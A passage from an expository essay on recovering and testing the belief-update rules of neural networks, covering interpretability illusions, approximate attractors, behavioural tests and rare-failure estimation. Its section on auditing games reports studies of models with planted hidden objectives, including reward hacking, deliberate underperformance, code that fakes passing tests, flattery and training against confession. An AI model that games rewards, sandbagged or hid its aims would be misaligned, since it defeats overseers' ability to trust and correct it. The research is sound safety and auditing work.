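For example, with α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, the minimum is about 300 trials. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. Borderline claims need many trials. If the claim is that swapping the activity of certain units changes the answer in more than 90% of cases, halving the gap between the true rate and 90% roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

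Sometimes several explanations still remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false discoveries in this field, recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. This can be useful for update rules, because a failure that every remaining rule predicts is well supported even if nobody knows which rule is right.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a network follows the capped rule from earlier, and an analyst fits a surrogate to sequences of one or two reports. Plain addition fits these perfectly, but it misses the capped rule's errors, which occur only in longer sequences.

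In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in trained transformers. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. They then measured how well the transformers predicted closing brackets whose opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier. The transformers were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

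The network makes each prediction by using its second attention layer to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that this layer compares by keeping only the directions in which they varied most, a common step before interpreting a network. A simplified model with four dimensions matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements, but on unfamiliar ones it disagreed much more often and did worse. A version with eight dimensions did poorly in some cases at nesting depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. An analyst who relied on these simplified models would have predicted failures that the original network does not have.

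Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The researchers made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so an analyst using it would have missed some of the original's failures.

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to complete Java code one character at a time. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these words to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages. But there was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java functions, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help identify the right bracket.

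One explanation for the gaps is that a method that keeps only the largest variation discards features that vary little across the training data, and these can still be essential on new inputs. Fitting the simplified model to a wider range of inputs might help, but features that vary little could still be lost. The experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time, so they do not show how large the gaps would be for a full explanation of a large model.

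Later work suggests that the usual scores can miss such gaps. He and colleagues fitted surrogate networks to a small system to estimate its integrated information, a measure of how much the system loses when it is split into separate parts. The surrogates predicted the system's behaviour with almost no error, but 1% of them got the measure wrong by more than 20%. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a common way of testing circuits raised their apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The test kept every outgoing connection of the chosen components, including those outside the circuit.

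### Line attractors that are only approximate

A qualitative label can mislead even when it describes a network's behaviour well. The best-studied example is the line attractor, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues used to explain how recurrent networks add up the sentiment of words. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues point out in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) that almost any change to the weights, however small, destroys an exact line attractor, because the eigenvalue along the line has to be exactly 1. Ordinary training will therefore almost never produce one.

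An approximate line attractor can still be accurate enough over short periods. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, a stored total keeps 98% of its value after 20 steps but less than 1% after 5,000. Ságodi and colleagues prove that small changes to the weights leave a slow path close to the original line, as long as the network returns to the line much faster than it drifts along it. The average error in the stored value is at most the maximum drift speed multiplied by the elapsed time.

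The researchers tested this theory on recurrent networks that had to remember an angle or keep track of a changing one. The ideal solution is a ring of fixed points, one for every angle. The trained networks all had a ring-shaped path, but the state usually drifted along it towards one of a limited number of stable points. This caused little error over the 256 steps used in training. Over longer periods, networks that had been equally accurate could differ greatly, depending on how many stable points they had. After a long delay, the remembered angle drifts towards one of a few particular values, which an analyst can predict by finding the stable points. The label "ring attractor" hides this systematic failure because it implies that the network remembers every angle equally well.

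#### Another reading of a well-known example

In 2013, Mante, Sussillo and others used a line attractor to explain how a recurrent network makes decisions. The network receives two noisy signals and a cue that determines which one matters, and must report whether that signal is positive or negative on average. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2025 preprint by Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, including Mante, proposes a different interpretation of a 100-unit network doing this task.

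In the new interpretation, when there is no signal, the supposed line attractor is a slow path to a single stable fixed point near the network's starting state. Once a signal arrives, the path has an unstable point between two stable fixed points, one for each possible answer. The signal shifts the unstable point so that the starting state lies on the side that leads to the correct answer.

The two interpretations predict different behaviour if the signals pause for a long time before the network has committed to an answer. An exact line attractor would preserve the evidence, while the slow path would let it fade. Over a short pause, the difference might be too small to notice. Marraffa and colleagues also found a weak signal that pushed the state along the path towards the wrong answer. The network still answered correctly because the state had started on the correct side of the unstable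 point. An analyst who looked only at the direction of the push would have predicted an error.

Part of the disagreement comes from the search for slow points. Marraffa and colleagues note that researchers subjectively choose the speed below which a point counts as slow. A point can fall below this threshold even if the network could not stay there indefinitely.

#### Features that survive a change in training

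In *Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure*, McMahan, Kleinman and Kao (2021) trained 1,920 recurrent networks on decision tasks to study which features of a network depend on how it was trained. They used four training methods, including gradient descent and a genetic algorithm. When the inputs were noisy enough, all four methods produced similar arrangements of fixed points. In harder tasks with up to six signals, only gradient descent and the genetic algorithm trained networks successfully. Activity patterns increasingly differed between these two methods, but the arrangement of fixed points remained similar.

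In the simplest task, the amount of noise during training changed the update rule. Networks trained with little noise gradually lost their evidence once the input stopped. Networks trained with more noise settled into one of two stable states, which preserved the answer the evidence had favoured. Both kinds of network had a line of slow points, so an analyst could have called either a line attractor, even though only the first kind would lose its answer during a long pause. Noise no longer had this effect when the networks had to choose among more than three signals.

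The label is still a useful rough description of a network's memory over the time scale of its task. To predict failures over longer periods, the analyst also has to measure how fast the state drifts and where it ends up.

### Decoding a belief and using it

Decoding a belief from a network does not show that the network uses it. Hennig and colleagues found that it does not even show that training put the belief there. *Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. In a similar example from AI, the paper describes a simple decoder that used the activity of a language model with random weights to predict, better than chance, whether film reviews were positive or negative.

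Analysts can guard against misleading rules by applying the same decoder to randomised versions of the network. The probability that the real network gives a better result than all of 20 random versions by chance is at most 1/21, or just under 5%. For large models, randomising one part of the network or shuffling the labels is enough, without retraining the model.

Passing this test is evidence that the information is specific to the trained network, but the network might still not use it. An intervention can test whether it does, as in the common-cause task.

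Interventions can also mislead. If an analyst removes a belief and the output stays the same, another part of the network may have compensated. If inserting a belief changes the output, it may have done so through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues called this second problem an "interpretability illusion" in 2023. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues respond that this definition of an illusion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method.

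The conclusion can also depend on the type of intervention. In one experiment from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with samples from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. A result is more convincing if several types of intervention support it.

### Familiar patterns and small networks

Analysts tend to look for rules they already know. Researchers thought a reward-trained agent was a model-based learner until Ji-An and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian rule. Friedman and colleagues describe a similar case in networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic used for hours on a clock. Early work found one algorithm, but later studies found that such networks can use several. Fitting methods can also force an unfamiliar rule into a familiar form, as when a linear regression makes a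 cap look like a leak.

Simple tasks can hide parts of a rule entirely. Friedman and colleagues compare this to early retina research, which used images of plain bars and grids. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so those experiments could not have revealed what these neurons do. Similarly, a task in which all reports are independent cannot reveal how a network treats copied reports.

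Scale is the hardest objection to answer. The most detailed accounts of update rules come from networks with a few thousand parameters or a few hundred units. In larger models, He and colleagues tested claims about mechanisms, using seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered each claim in advance, along with the number of interventions they expected to need, and confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits. The number of interventions was within the predicted range in 89% of cases. But these claims were about which attention heads carry an answer, not how a model revises a belief. The experiments are good evidence that careful tests of mechanisms can work in models of this size, but weaker evidence that researchers could recover a complete update rule from one.

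### Checks on an extracted rule

The most informative test inputs are ones for which the proposed rule and its alternatives make different predictions, such as a long pause when one rule leaks and the other does not. The analyst should write down the prediction before running the test, because it is easy to find a rule that explains the result afterwards.

Repeated training runs show whether a rule is typical or specific to one network. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A description of a single network would have been wrong for many of the others. But a rule can be correct for one model and appear in no other training run, so if the aim is to predict the failures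 of one deployed model, it is more useful to repeat the analysis of that model. Bayat Makou et al. recommend keeping only the connections that appear in most of the repeated extractions.

In a blind analysis, a colleague prepares a mix of networks, including untrained ones and ones that follow a known rule, and the analyst describes all of them before learning which is which. This is a stricter version of a recovery test, because the analyst cannot adjust the method to get the expected answer. Registering claims in advance also prevents such adjustments, but it does not hide which network the analyst is studying.

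| Check | Objection it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on held-out inputs | A simplified model may fail on unfamiliar inputs | Other kinds of unfamiliar input; different mechanisms that give the same answers |
| Interventions | The network may not use a belief that an analyst can decode | Several explanations may still pass; the effect may come from an unusual pathway |
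| Comparison with random networks | A decoder may find patterns without any training | The network may still ignore the information |
| Repeated training runs | A label may describe an accident of one run | The same mistaken interpretation of every run; too expensive for large models |
| Blind analysis | Analysts may see the rule they expect | Rules that nobody thought to consider |
| The same tests on larger models and harder tasks | A method may work only on small networks | Models and tasks beyond those tested |

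## Rule analysis compared with behavioural testing

Checking an extracted rule takes time that an analyst could spend testing the network's answers instead. Behavioural testing doesn't need a rule, so it avoids the risk of relying on a wrong one. But its results cover only the inputs that somebody tries, while a rule can be used to predict the network's answer to any input. Rule analysis doesn't always require access to the network's internals, since Ji-An and colleagues recovered rules from choices alone.

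### The limits of random testing

If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that n random tests all miss the failure is (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. For a network that passes 10,000 tests, the bound is about 0.03%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

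Rare failures can still matter, and random testing can miss them. Suppose a network tracks coin flips and goes wrong only after 20 heads in a row. A fair coin produces 20 heads in 20 flips once in 1,048,576 attempts on average, so 10,000 random 20-flip tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the error. A 95% chance would take about 3.1 million tests. An analyst who knew that the network's rule broke down after long runs would test 20 heads in a row from the start.

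The bound also applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. If the network later processes 20-flip sequences from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, 12% of them will trigger the error.

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs on which the failure is more likely, then gives each one less weight. With the 90% coin, each run of 20 heads would count as 0.0000078 of a failure, and the average over many tests would approach the fair coin's rate of about one in a million.

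*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with an internal method on small transformers. The internal method fitted a probability distribution to the scores the transformer gives each token, then extrapolated to rare outputs. Both methods beat random sampling, but importance sampling did better. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as one in a billion, where a tester would need about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. One method it describes splits each internal vector into a part that points towards the rare output and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. The estimate can be biased if the two parts are not independent.

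Calculating a failure rate from a network's internals is hard even for tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One, with 432 parameters, finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of ten. According to *AlgZoo*, an estimate from this network's internals that was as accurate as random sampling, using the same amount of computation, would be a major research breakthrough. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports better results for feed-forward networks with random weights, but describes trained networks as a key challenge. For now, sampling is usually the better way to estimate how often a network fails, while analysing its rule is more useful for finding where it fails.

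### Structured behavioural tests

A tester can choose inputs deliberately without knowing the network's mechanism. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. The tester lists abilities that the task requires, such as handling negation, and tries to write three kinds of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers, such as "The food is not poor."
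- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the name of a city, and checks that the prediction stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change whose effect should have a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the tweet seem more positive.

Invariance and directional tests don't require knowing the correct answer, and both are suited to testing belief updating. Reordering independent reports about a fixed fact should leave the belief unchanged (invariance), and a report of A should never lower the probability of A (directional).

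Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. Adding a negative phrase made Google's score more positive in 34.6% of cases. Negation caused more failures, especially in sentences like "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff." Microsoft's classifier failed on 98.4% of such sentences, Google's and Amazon's on 100%, BERT on 74% and RoBERTa on 30.2%.

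Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's analysis of recurrent networks implied a similar failure, because the effect of "not" had mostly faded after ten tokens. The CheckList results come from other models, so they don't confirm that rule, but they show that a tester can find the same kind of weakness without examining the weights. Ordinary test data had hidden the problem, since BERT and RoBERTa were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on film reviews that contained negation, yet failed simple negation tests. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

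The method also takes little time. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Participants without guidance found an average of 2.2 serious faults. Those with a list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had tools for generating test cases found 6.2. In a separate five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's classifier found many previously unknown faults, although it already tested the product extensively.

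The list of abilities helped because people tend to test only what occurs to them. Participants who had the list covered an average of 7.5 abilities, compared with 3.2 for those without it. A model that passes every test can still have faults, including in abilities that aren't on the list.

### Memory errors with an uncertain cause

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) used behavioural tests to expose errors before anyone had explained the mechanism behind them. Its task requires a network to remember one bit. Each sequence consists of the instructions "write", "read" and "ignore", each followed by 0 or 1. The bit after "read" must match the bit after the most recent "write". The correct update rule therefore replaces the stored bit at each "write" and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

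Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 256 instructions, of which 80% were "ignore" and 10% each were "read" and "write". The transformers could appear perfect on new sequences of this kind. The researchers then tested them on sparse sequences, with 98% "ignore" instructions, and dense ones, with 10%. The chance that 100 instructions in a row contain no "write" is about 1 in 38,000 with the training proportions and 37% in the sparse sequences, so long gaps between "write" instructions were common in the sparse tests.

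The transformers made occasional errors on both sparse and dense sequences. An LSTM trained on one-twentieth as much data made none in any of 100 training runs. The best fix for the transformers was to add sparse and dense sequences to their training data, which left 6 of 25 runs with no detected errors. Each evaluation used more than 300,000 predictions, so by the 3/n formula even these six could have an error rate of up to about 1 in 100,000.

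The transformers made errors both over long gaps and in dense sequences, and looking only at recent tokens would explain just the errors over long gaps. Liu and colleagues proposed that attention may also spread too thinly over a long sequence or settle on the wrong position. When they trained transformers to concentrate their attention, the errors became rarer and the attention patterns easier to read, but some transformers still attended strongly to an outdated "write".

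These errors are only partly systematic. They are more common on sparse sequences, but nobody could predict which sparse sequences would cause them. The error rate also varied widely between training runs, so a rule extracted from one transformer might not predict another's errors.

### Tests built from the correct rule

An analyst who knows how the correct belief should change can also use that knowledge to generate tests. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for tasks with a finite set of states in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They used the principle behind L* that two histories should allow exactly the same continuations if and only if they reach the same state.

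The continuations may need to be long. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that stores no information about the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It would score highly on a test of single moves.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of turns. The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with altered street lengths, or random walks. The compression score measures whether a transformer allows the same continuations after two routes to the same state. The distinction score takes two different states and measures the share of continuations legal from only one of them that the transformer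 recognises as such. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with a random legal one, to test whether errors in the transformers' implied maps mattered in practice.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
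| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The state tests identified the two fragile transformers, although all three did almost equally well on legal turns. But the transformer trained on random walks handled detours despite a compression score of only 0.50, so a poor score doesn't always mean a failure in practice. The tests also don't show which rule the network follows instead of the correct one.

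In belief updating, the test that brings a network to the same belief by several routes corresponds to the compression score. A distinction test would start from different beliefs and compare probabilities instead of lists of permitted continuations. For example, with the 0.8 source and a fixed fact, a report of B should bring the probability of A to 0.5 after "A" and to 0.80 after "A, A". Both tests require the analyst to know the correct belief state.

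The correct rule can also show when a behaviour should be absent. Feder and Urbanke trained some transformers on sequences in which every token's successors shared a common pattern, and others on sequences without one. When a token appeared for the first time, the successors of other tokens could help predict what followed it only if there was a shared pattern. In one setting with a shared pattern, the transformer saved 0.793 bits compared with giving every token equal probability. Without the pattern, it saved less than 0.0005 bits. Feder and Urbanke caution that matching the reference's accuracy does not establish that a transformer calculates Bayesian posteriors.

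### Using internal evidence to predict new behaviour

Internal evidence is most useful when two networks pass the same tests but will behave differently on other inputs. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a matching feed-forward network, like the one they built, for any one chosen delay. Tests at other delays might still tell the two apart.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks in which several rules gave perfect accuracy on familiar inputs. They could use a transformer's attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. But disabling parts of the transformers showed that some of the patterns that predicted a rule also suppressed it.

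An internal pattern can therefore be a useful warning sign without causing the failure. However, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found that, across five tasks, features that contributed to a language model's answers predicted its correctness on changed inputs more reliably than other features did. Causal evidence is especially valuable to someone studying a single deployed model, who has no similar models on which to check whether a warning sign works.

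### Finding planted faults

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which involved reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores the model). In a game by Taylor and colleagues, access to the models' answers was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed. Four teams are too few to compare methods reliably, and people cannot repeat a game once they know which behaviour was planted.

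Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every version not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

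| Agent's access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing plain text from prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus generating the user's side of conversations set up by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus replies whose opening words a helper model chose | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changing internal activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's text. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

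One model had a planted bias against AI regulation. In one version of this model, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal activity into more interpretable features. Two of the text-based tools raised the number to 15. In another model, which wrote programs that faked success on tests, the autoencoder revealed features related to programming problems, but the agent still failed to identify the behaviour.

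These results are strong evidence that access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better audit. They are weaker evidence about rule analysis, because none of the internal tools was meant to recover an update rule. The tools highlighted features or changed the model's replies, and the agent had to interpret their output.

The planted behaviours also differ from faulty belief updating. The closest match is deferring to users even when they are wrong, which resembles giving their claims too much weight. The agent found this behaviour in 17 of 64 investigations with chat alone and in 41 when it could read transcripts from Petri, a tool that tests models in long conversations. But a model can agree with a user without changing the probability it assigns to the user's claim. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to measure the model's beliefs before and after the user makes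 the claim.

Most of the other behaviours are preferences or habits, such as flattery, that an auditor can describe in a sentence. A leak that halves the weight of old evidence is a numerical error and may not look odd in any single answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that behaviours planted through narrow training may leave clearer internal traces than those that emerge during ordinary training. A closer comparison would be to plant known update rules in models and ask auditors to recover them. Cheng and colleagues' method of training models to follow belief-updating equations could be used to create these models.

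### Access, cost and coverage

Internal analysis could in principle prove that a network never fails on any input in a whole class, which no number of tests can do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that such proofs are well beyond current methods for large, general systems. By then, researchers had proved limits on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, but with great difficulty.

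| Approach | Access needed | Main cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | Answers | About 3/p runs to catch a failure with rate p | The overall failure rate | Rare failures and their causes |
| Structured tests | Answers | Hours of a tester's time | Failures in abilities on the tester's list | Failures nobody thought to list |
| State-equivalence tests | Answers and the correct states | Working out the correct states | Histories that the network wrongly merges or separates | The rule behind the errors |
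| Rule fitted to answers | Many sequences of answers | Data collection and recovery tests | Likely failures on inputs nobody has tried | Behaviour outside the range of the data |
| Rule read from internals | Weights and activations | Specialist work that is hard even on small networks | The mechanism, and failures it implies | Details lost when the analyst simplifies the network |

### A procedure that uses both

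Suppose a network reads reports about a fixed fact from the 0.8 source. It follows the leaky rule L' = 0.5L + evidence, but the analyst doesn't know this.

1. **Run random tests.** The analyst draws 100 random sequences of three reports and compares the answer that the network favours with the one that the Bayesian reference favours. They disagree in about 16 cases. The network is right about the fact 80% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the reference.
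2. **Group the failures.** Every disagreement comes from A, A, B or B, B, A. The last report has outweighed the two before it.
3. **Fit a rule.** The analyst plots the change in log-odds after each report against the log-odds before it. For reports of A, the points lie on the line 1.386 − 0.5L, which suggests a leak.
4. **List the alternatives.** The network might ignore everything except the latest report. It might also follow the optimal rule for a fact that flips with probability 0.25, which gives nearly the same answers as the leak on short sequences from this source.
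5. **Choose a test that separates them.** The leak and the optimal rule differ more after strong evidence, so the analyst supplies ten reports of A from a source that is right 95% of the time, then one report of B from the 0.8 source.

| Rule | A, A, B | B, A, A | Ten strong reports of A, then an ordinary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reference for a fixed fact | 0.80 | 0.80 | almost 1 |
| Leaky rule | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
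| Optimal rule for flips with probability 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Latest report only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With a language model, random scatter could hide the difference between 0.41 and 0.36, but is much less likely to hide the one between 0.83 and 0.42.

6. **Look inside if possible.** The analyst tries to decode the number of earlier reports of each kind from the network's internal state, with untrained networks as a control. If the numbers are still there, the network may have the evidence but not use it, and better prompting or a small amount of training might help. If they are missing, a separate program may have to keep the count. An intervention that changes the stored belief can then check whether half of the change survives the next report, as the leaky rule predicts.
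7. **Return to random tests.** This time, the analyst compares the network's answers with the leaky rule instead of the Bayesian reference. If 3,000 new sequences show no departure beyond the usual scatter, the 95% upper bound on the share of such sequences that break the rule is about 0.1%. The new tests should include longer sequences, sources of different reliability and steps without a report, because three-report sequences could never reveal a separate fault that begins after 20.
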